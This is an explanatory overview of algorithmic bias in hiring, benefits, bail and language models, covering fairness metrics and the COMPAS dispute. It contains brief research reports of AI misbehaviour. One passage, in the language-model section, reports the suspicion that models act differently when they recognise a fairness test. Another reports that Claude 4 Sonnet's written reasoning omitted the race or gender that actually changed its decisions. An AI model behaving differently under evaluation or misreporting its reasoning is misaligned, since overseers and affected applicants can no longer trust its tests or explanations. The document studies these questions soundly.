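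The engineers made the models neutral to the particular terms they had found, but could not rule out that other terms would have the same effect. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Amazon replied that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. It is therefore unclear whether any woman was denied a job because of the tool.

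Dastin does not report which label the engineers trained the models to predict, so the usual explanation, that the tool preferred men because most of the résumés came from men, is incomplete. If 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the company hires 10% of each, the word "women's" on a résumé does not help predict who was hired. The word would lower a score if managers had hired women at a lower rate or, even at equal rates, if the models rewarded resemblance to the 1,000 people hired, 900 of whom were men.

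The American company pymetrics built hiring models that favored applicants who resembled a client's current employees. Applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database, so the label in effect recorded whether someone already worked there. Suppose 80% of a client's employees play cautiously, compared with 50% of the database. If both sets carry equal weight, a cautious player scores 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 and an incautious one 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29. With pymetrics's usual threshold of 0.5, the model recommends only the cautious players, whether or not caution helps them do the job. If cautious play is rarer in one racial group, the model will recommend a smaller share of its members.

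In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied what these models did in practice. This is the Stanford hiring study that news outlets reported in June 2026. It covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers used a test from US employment guidelines, often called the four-fifths rule. Under this test, a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if it selects members at less than 80% of the rate for the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant.

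Across all applications, pymetrics passed. Its models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the Asian and Black rates were about 0.91 and 0.90 times the White rate. But the guidelines apply to individual jobs. A system that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still recommend men and women at equal rates overall. Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately if at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and corrected for the large number of tests.

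| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Additional recommendations if these positions had matched the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

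Only four positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. The news article *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (Sunil, 2026) quotes the researchers as giving the second row's figures, 26% and 15%, as shares of applicants, but in the paper they are shares of applications.

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the true number of affected positions may be higher. More seriously, nobody measured how well applicants would have done the jobs, so there is no way to tell whether a model with smaller gaps would have served the employers equally well. Training on current employees is a plausible cause of the gaps, but the paper does not trace them to that data, and pymetrics says it tries to remove group differences from every model. The results do show that a system can produce racial gaps without being given an applicant's name, CV or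 race.

The study, which Creel co-wrote, also bears on Creel and Hellman's argument that an arbitrary rule becomes a moral concern when everyone uses it. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If rejections were independent and happened at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3% (0.418⁴). In a more careful calculation using each position's own rejection rate, the researchers also found more people rejected from every position than independence predicts. The models differed, but they used the same gameplay results for each applicant, because pymetrics keeps those results for 330 days.

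For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The number of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to matched the number expected if firms decided independently. But the economists had made their fictitious applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so good employers judging separately would often reject the same weak ones. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the clustering in rejections came from employers sharing a vendor.

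### Face analysis and missing examples

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. The researchers used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products mislabelled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Two public collections of faces that developers used for testing were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so a developer who checked a product on them could easily have missed the problem. The study measured errors on these photographs and did not follow any decision about a particular person.

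Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively. Public exposure may have prompted the improvement, but the scores alone are not enough to determine whether the companies changed their training data, their methods or both.

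The US National Institute of Standards and Technology provided better evidence about the cause. In 2019 it tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match photographs of two different people when those people were Asian or African American than when they were White. Some algorithms developed in China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters, although this was not a controlled comparison.

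### Nationality in the Dutch benefits model

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials included nationality among the indicators in an automated risk model, which selected applications for staff to check. The tax administration helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. It pays first and checks later, and from 2011 it focused increasingly on fraud. Pressure to catch fraud grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The administration wrongly treated parents as fraudsters, and some had to repay thousands of euros.

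A tip in April 2017 prompted the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to investigate. That July, the tax administration told the authority that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of its benefits department admitted that its earlier statements had been wrong or incomplete. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the authority published in July 2020, found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful because a less intrusive method was available, and discriminatory because the difference in treatment had no objective justification.

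The state secretary for finance recalled in a letter to parliament that she had endorsed these conclusions (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). The government resigned over the scandal in early 2021, and the authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million the same year. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the administration said it had stopped using dual nationality in the model in October 2018 and deleted the data by mid-2020.

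The problem came from people as well as software. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation found managers had told staff to use people's nationality and appearance to judge whether they might be committing fraud. The tax office also kept a secret list of suspected fraudsters, and being on it raised a parent's risk score for childcare benefits. Human suspicion could therefore become an input to the model.

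The authority's finding concerns an indicator that officials chose to include, so it would stand even if the model had learned from accurate records of fraud. The case is therefore strong evidence of discriminatory design and policy, but weak evidence that a model learned bias from its training data. Disputes about the tax administration's other systems continue. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes the authority's doubts about the legality of more than 50 of the administration's algorithms. The administration answers that the authority has only questioned their legality.

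### Would people have decided better?

An unequal result is a reason to look for a better way to make decisions, but dropping the model may not be an improvement. At the hospital, doctors had the final say over most enrolments and could have corrected the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have raised it to 26.9%. Because human review had changed little, the useful comparison for the hospital was between the old label and a new one.

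A comparison is harder to make for hiring because the available percentages measure different things. In the experiment with fictitious applications, employers discriminated against distinctively Black names for about 7% of positions, while 10.6% of pymetrics positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The fictitious applicants were equally qualified, so a gap in replies indicates discrimination directly, whereas the pymetrics gaps could partly reflect differences relevant to the job. Some firms in the experiment may also have used screening software, so the experiment does not show what human recruiters do alone.

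At bail hearings, US judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, partly by judging whether the person will come back to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City records to predict which defendants would fail to appear. The records came from judges' decisions, but the label was what defendants did after release, so the model could learn where the judges went wrong. If it had been trained to predict whom judges jailed, it would have learned to copy them, as a hiring model trained on who was hired copies managers.

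The obstacle was selective labels, meaning that nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have appeared in court. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants, and the lenient judge releases 90 while the strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all known, and let the model choose the 10 riskiest to jail. That leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 failed to appear, the model chose better than the strict judge.

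This method can only simulate jailing more people, because no one knows what the defendants jailed by the lenient judge would have done if released. To simulate also releasing people whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. Judges may have seen warning signs that the records left out, so the researchers also checked how the results would change if jailed defendants were riskier than released defendants with similar records.

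The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* estimates that, with the same number of people in jail, the model could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1%. Or it could reduce the number in jail by 42% without any rise in failures to appear. A court could not have both benefits in full, because they are two ways of using the same improvement. In the simulations, these gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

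No court tried the policy, and the comparison assumes that judges should care only about the outcomes it counts. A judge who releases a somewhat risky defendant so that the defendant can keep a job or look after her children may be pursuing a different aim rather than making a mistake. Judges may also ignore a model's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in which judges could overrule an algorithm, and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm, so a court that banned overruling would lose some good decisions.

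## Do language models make biased or unethical choices?

The hospital, hiring and bail models each learned to predict one outcome from one kind of record. A language model learns to predict text, much of it from the web, and people use it for decisions whose outcomes it was not trained to predict. An employer can paste a CV into ChatGPT and ask whether to interview the applicant. The answer depends on associations in the training text, the developer's later training, and how the employer words the request.

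### From word associations to ranked CVs

Researchers first measured these associations in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A word's gender association is its average similarity to words such as "he" and "man" minus its average similarity to words such as "she" and "woman". If "engineer" averages 0.40 with the male words and 0.25 with the female ones, it leans male by 0.15. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that arithmetic on embeddings could complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". A year later Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan found that embeddings learned from ordinary text reproduced biases that psychologists had measured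 in people.

These older embeddings give each word one fixed list. Today's language models compute a new list for each word from the text around it, and use the result to estimate

P(next word | preceding text).

If the training text usually continues "the nurse said that" with "she", the model gives "she" a higher probability too.

Some language models produce embeddings of whole documents, which an employer can use to rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three such models on 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They added names associated with Black or White men or women to otherwise identical CVs, selected the 10% most similar to each job description, and checked whether each group had an equal share. White names had a significant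 advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men had an advantage over Black men in all 27 tests that compared them.

However, Wilson and Caliskan had chosen names to reflect the sizes of the two populations, so the White men's names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black men's in a large collection of text. When they used equally common names, the racial result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The original result may therefore reflect how rare a name is more than the race it suggests. That distinction makes little difference to an applicant, since a minority's distinctive names will usually be rarer in text. The three models also derive from Mistral-7B, so they are not independent evidence about language models in general.

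### What preference training changes

After learning to predict text, a chatbot usually goes through preference training, or training on human feedback. People compare or rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they preferred. This can reduce stated prejudice (prejudice in what a model writes when someone asks it about a group) without necessarily reducing unequal decisions (different outcomes for people who differ only in their group).

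In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models judge people by their dialect. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans, and paired each with a translation into standard American English. They put each tweet into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities that models gave to words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. They also ran the test with unrelated tweets in the two dialects.

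To see what preference training does, the researchers compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. The table lists the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans when the researchers named the group, and with speakers of the dialect when they did not name it. The numbers are the average favourability of each model's stereotypes, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

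| | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy (−0.22) | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic (1.05) |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy (−1.15) | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious (−1.03) |

The small improvement in the bottom row is not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues explain the contrast this way: developers know that the web contains open racism, so they filter it out and train against it, but they had no comparable measures against dialect prejudice. Larger models handled the dialect better but had stronger hidden stereotypes.

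The dialect also affected the models' decisions. Across 12 versions of five models, the jobs least associated with the dialect included psychologist, professor and economist, while those most associated with it included cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in the dialect and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they favoured a death sentence over life in prison in 27.7% of cases with the dialect and 22.8% with standard English.

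These percentages are good evidence that dialect alone can change a model's output, but they do not predict real court sentences, because no court would decide a case this way. Single features such as "ain't" also triggered the stereotypes, and extra tests suggested that the models were not just marking down any dialect or non-standard English. The newest model in the study was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

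### Decisions that favour women and Black applicants

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a different pattern when it stated people's race and sex explicitly. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), researchers used a language model to help write 70 yes-or-no decision scenarios, ranging from approving a mortgage to granting parole. "Yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They filled each scenario with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, producing 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability p that Claude 2.0 gave to "yes".

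The discrimination score is the average difference in the log-odds of a "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), between a group and the baseline, a 60-year-old White man. A score of 1 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-White groups, and it disfavoured people over 60. When names were the only sign of race and gender, the advantages shrank, and the one for Black people was no longer significant.

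Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the people who rated Claude's answers may have had different preferences from the typical US voter, or that training against racism and sexism had generalised too far. They did not test either explanation.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that most newer models favoured applicants with Black names, and most favoured women. The study gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs, identical except for a typically Black or White name, and asked whether to advance each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points across all pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not significant after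 correcting for the number of tests. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant racial or gender gap.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, probably because of changes in preference training. But GPT-3.5 is their only model from 2023, and Claude 2.0 already favoured women and non-White people that year. The pattern could therefore reflect differences between developers rather than changes over time.

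A model that favours women for interviews may still estimate lower salaries for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made a male and a female version of each of 2,484 CVs, with the same work history, education and skills in both. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for every version, first as a recruiter and then as a senior personnel expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. With GPT-4o-mini as the recruiter, the difference averaged $899.

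Part of that gap came from wording. The male versions contained phrases such as "technical lead" and the female ones phrases such as "people manager", which could suggest different jobs. The researchers then gave both versions of 300 CVs the same phrases, so that only the name, title and pronouns differed. A male identity still raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the senior role. Where identity had a detectable effect, it explained roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

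### Why the prompt and setting matter

The same model can favour opposite groups on different tasks, so differences between models cannot explain all of these disagreements. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing among job candidates but gave them lower salaries than equally qualified men.

Lukk tested 14 models on 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated one appeal at a time from 1 to 5, appeals with Black names scored 0.09 points higher than those with White names, and Hispanic and Asian names also had small advantages. When the models ranked several appeals together, appeals with Asian names ranked 0.067 positions lower than those with White names, and Black names showed no effect.

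Lukk also asked the models to divide $10,000 among the people who made the appeals. When the appeals were identical except for the names, nearly every model gave everyone the same amount. When the stories also differed, making the racial comparison less obvious, the average gap between White and other names rose from $36 to $121. He concludes that obvious tests understate bias. Some of the increase may be noise, however, because the average ignores the direction of each model's gap. Chance differences in opposite directions therefore add up instead of canceling out, and they are more likely to appear once a model stops dividing the money equally.

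Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for Lukk's reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, and did not find it. None of their 36 comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. For hiring, a larger set of rankings ruled out a penalty of more than about 0.05 positions in a list of four. The rankings for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

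In the same rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, an effect about as large as, or larger than, any effect of race or gender. An employer who always lists applicants alphabetically would give that advantage to the same people each time.

Some researchers suspect that models behave well in such tests because they recognize them as tests. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models the earlier requests and asked what they were for. For obvious racial comparisons, 89% of the answers mentioned a test of fairness or bias. The figure was the same for comparisons in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and the models ranked the applicants equal in both kinds of comparison. A tie is reasonable when the applications are otherwise identical, so these ties are not evidence that the models were hiding a preference.

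Karvonen and Marks (2025) show in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that simple tests can miss bias. They asked models to screen CVs without discriminating and found almost no racial or gender gap. Then they added a real company's name, location and published culture statement. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, and the racial gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 6 to 9 points. Every gap that appeared favoured Black applicants or women. Removing phrases about diversity from the company's statement made little difference.

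Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts with little context, so their null result may not hold for an employer whose prompt describes the company and sets a strict standard. Results can also depend on which CVs a test compares. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with and without names, and found that one Gemini model marked down a weak CV when it had a name, whether the name was a man's or a woman's. A test that compared only men's names with women's could have missed this.

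### Learning right and wrong from a crowd

Each of these tests has a clear standard, because two people with the same qualifications should get the same answer. Many ethical questions have no such standard. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, tried to teach a model ordinary moral judgement by example. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, they describe training Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations.

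Delphi's judgements depended on context, not only on whether a sentence contained good or bad words. It judged killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On situations left out of its training, it matched the crowd's judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on judgements from the same collection. GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included a few examples, so some of the gap between Delphi and GPT-4 probably reflects Delphi's exposure to the crowd's labels.

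The score also measures agreement with people's judgements, which could be wrong. Most of the people who supplied them were educated White Americans. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi had limited awareness of other cultures and reproduced common social biases. Only about 28,000 of its training examples, less than 2%, came from a dataset about social bias. Delphi could also be inconsistent. It called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable", according to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*.

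The method draws on John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed finding moral principles by looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. He later argued that principles of justice should also correct those judgements, since a whole society can share a prejudice. Jiang and colleagues accept this objection and recommend combining learning from examples with explicit rules, although Delphi learns only from examples.

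Lukk's study of appeals for money shows that general-purpose models have absorbed human moral judgements without a special dataset. The models gave $469 more on average to people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had caused it themselves, for instance by quitting a job. Among people with a stigmatised problem such as alcoholism, those who had started to address it received $795 more than those who had not. These differences were several times larger than any racial or gender gap and appeared across models and tasks. The largest models tended to follow the pattern most closely.

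Surveys find that people in Western countries judge need in much the same way. Whether a model should copy them depends on the purpose of the money. A charity that funds recovery has a reason to ask about treatment, but an emergency rent fund may have decided that blame is irrelevant. If that fund uses a language model without stating that policy, the model may apply the public's view of blame.

### Remedies

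The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues told Claude 2.0 either that discrimination is illegal or to decide as if it had never seen the person's protected characteristics. Either instruction cut the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 54%. The decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the instructions did not work by making every answer the same. But Karvonen and Marks used similar instructions throughout their experiments and still found gaps of up to 15 points for some combinations of model, context and instruction.

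Removing names from CVs has the same weakness as deleting the protected characteristic from a hiring model, because other details can still reveal that characteristic. Karvonen and Marks took the names off CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory.

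Preference training reduces stated prejudice more reliably than prejudice about dialect, so it can make a model look fairer than it is. It may also have produced the preferences for women and Black applicants. The evidence on filtering the training text is even weaker. Hofmann and colleagues credit filtering with removing some open racism, but they did not measure its effect separately. A filter that looks for slurs would also miss text that mocks a dialect without using slurs.

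Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal representations instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran the model on invented profiles that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after adjustment for how much each number normally varies, gives a direction u that tracks the characteristic. They then found the midpoint b between the groups' average positions along u. When the model later reads a real CV, the edit replaces each activation v with

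v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the activation's position along u. Suppose White applicants average 3 on this scale and Black applicants 1, so that b = 2. An activation at 3.4 moves to 2, and so does one at 0.8, while everything unrelated to that direction stays the same.

In four open models, the edit reduced racial and gender gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only demographic clue was a college, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. In settings where the models had been unbiased, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%.

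Editing lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. A cruder edit, which set the position along u to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The experiments covered only Black and White applicants and only men and women, so editing for other groups would require separate directions. Editing also requires access to the model's activations. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet normally lacks this access and would depend on the developer to make the change.

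## How is unequal treatment measured, and why do the measures conflict?

The name-swapping tests of language models compare people who are identical on paper. Real defendants and job applicants differ in many ways, so researchers usually compare a model's results for whole groups. They have proposed more than a dozen measures, and a model can look fair by one and unfair by another on the same data. This happened in 2016 with COMPAS, a tool US courts used to predict reoffending.

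### Comparing groups

The counts below come from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 investigation by ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom. Its reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where courts used them mainly to decide whom to hold before trial. They then searched public records for new arrests within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. In the table, "flagged" means a score of 5 or more, and a new arrest counts as reoffending.

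| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The base rate, or share who reoffended, was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. The main fairness measures compare rates calculated from the same counts.

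| Rate | Calculation | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable decisions | Not flagged ÷ everyone | 41.2% | 65.2% |
| False positive rate | Flagged non-reoffenders ÷ all non-reoffenders | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| Recall | Flagged reoffenders ÷ all reoffenders | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Flagged reoffenders ÷ everyone flagged | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| Reoffending among those not flagged | Unflagged reoffenders ÷ everyone not flagged | 35.0% | 28.8% |

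Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and COMPAS fails it by 24 percentage points. The measure reflects the moral view that a group should get its share of opportunities regardless of its members' records. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to jobs and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Demographic parity also ignores who is selected within each group. An employer could satisfy it by interviewing the best tenth of the men who apply and a random tenth of the women.

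Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates and equal recall across groups, so that people who behave the same way run the same risk of a mistake. A Black defendant who would not reoffend should be no more likely to be jailed than a White defendant who would not reoffend. COMPAS fails on both rates because it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often and missed White reoffenders more often.

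Equal PPV, also called predictive parity, requires that a flag be right equally often in each group. If it isn't, a judge has a reason to take a flag more seriously for one race than for the other. Calibration applies the same requirement to every score, so a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance of the outcome in every group. COMPAS scores are not probabilities, so researchers check whether people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in each group. Chouldechova found that this was approximately true of Black and White defendants in Broward County.

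A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a court flags everyone with a score of 0.6 or 0.9. If 80 of the 100 people it flags in one group score 0.6 and the rest score 0.9, the group's positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.66. If the proportions are reversed in the other group, its PPV is 0.84, even though the scores are calibrated in both groups.

Calibration also does not protect a group whose records contain little useful information. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that such groups tend to get less extreme scores and can therefore lose out when an organisation selects the people with the highest scores. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups will fall seriously ill. The first group has good records, so a model can give a quarter of its members a score of 0.65 and the rest 0.05. The second group has poor records, so the model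 gives everyone in it 0.20. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but a care programme that accepts people above 0.5 will take nobody from the second group.

### The four-fifths rule

The disparate impact ratio divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by that of the most favoured group. For COMPAS it is 41.2/65.2, or 0.63. In employment, the usual threshold is 0.8, the four-fifths rule in the pymetrics study. US federal agencies adopted it in 1978 to help decide which hiring tests to investigate. It is not a strict cut-off in the text published by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). A smaller difference between groups can also count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

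In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim call it a mistake to treat the rule as the legal definition of discrimination, as developers often do. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Statistical evidence is only the first step in a case. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the plaintiffs can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs.

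The ratio also doesn't account for chance. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms, one with 100 applicants of each sex and one with 10. Both hire 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed the rule for disadvantaging men instead of women. Even the larger firm's result is weak evidence of unequal treatment. If that firm treated men and women alike, a difference at least this large would arise about 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance.

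An employer can fail the rule by recruiting more widely. Suppose a company hires 24% of its male applicants and 20 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.83. It then advertises to women, attracts another 100 female applicants and hires 10 of them. It has hired more women, but its ratio has fallen to 0.63. The guidelines make an exception when special recruiting has changed the pool of applicants.

The result can also depend on which decision the ratio compares. If a bank refuses 2% of one group and 1% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99, even though the first group is refused twice as often.

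Despite these faults, the rule can be applied without information about outcomes, which is why Bommasani and colleagues could apply it to pymetrics's models. A developer testing a model before release often has more information. Raghavan and Kim argue that regulators should encourage developers to use it, rather than simply to adjust a model until its selection rates match.

The rule's official status in the United States is now in doubt. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards race-based decisions. The OPM, which manages the federal civil service, then removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule. Crowell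 & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact.

### Comparing individuals

Equal group rates are compatible with arbitrary treatment of the people inside each group. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. In the notation of Beretta, Santangelo and colleagues (2019), in *The invisible power of fairness*, a model M that assigns each person a probability of each decision must satisfy

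D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where d measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and D measures how differently the model treats them. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.1. A bank that approves everyone above a score of 0.5 breaks this condition, because applicants at 0.499 and 0.501 are nearly identical but get opposite answers.

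Choosing d is difficult. At the sales company that gave men the best client accounts, a woman might have sold less than a man of equal ability. The two are similar if d compares ability, but not if it compares sales. If the company compares sales, individual fairness will preserve the inequality that the unequal accounts created.

A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. To check this, an analyst infers the person's underlying traits from the records, changes the group in a model of cause and effect, and recalculates everything that the change affects. Suppose that at the sales company, yearly sales equal ability, plus 20 for anyone with a good account, and only men get good accounts. A woman with sales of 50 has an ability of 50, and as a man she would have sold 70. A hiring score based on sales fails the test because it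 would change with her gender, while a score based on inferred ability passes because her ability would still be 50.

Name-swapping tests change only the name on a CV, so they are narrower than counterfactual fairness, which also covers the ways in which being a woman may already have affected the rest of the CV. Applying counterfactual fairness requires knowing what causes what and how strongly, and analysts can seldom determine either from ordinary records. Two analysts with different causal models could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same decision was fair. Philosophers also disagree about what it would mean to change a person's race while keeping everything that race did not cause.

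### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants.

Criminal history and age explain only part of the difference. Chouldechova found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

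Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a flag was about equally reliable for both races. ProPublica's own figures support this claim about predictive value, since 63% of flagged Black defendants reoffended, compared with 59% of flagged White defendants. Other researchers, led by Anthony Flores, reported that the scores were also well calibrated.
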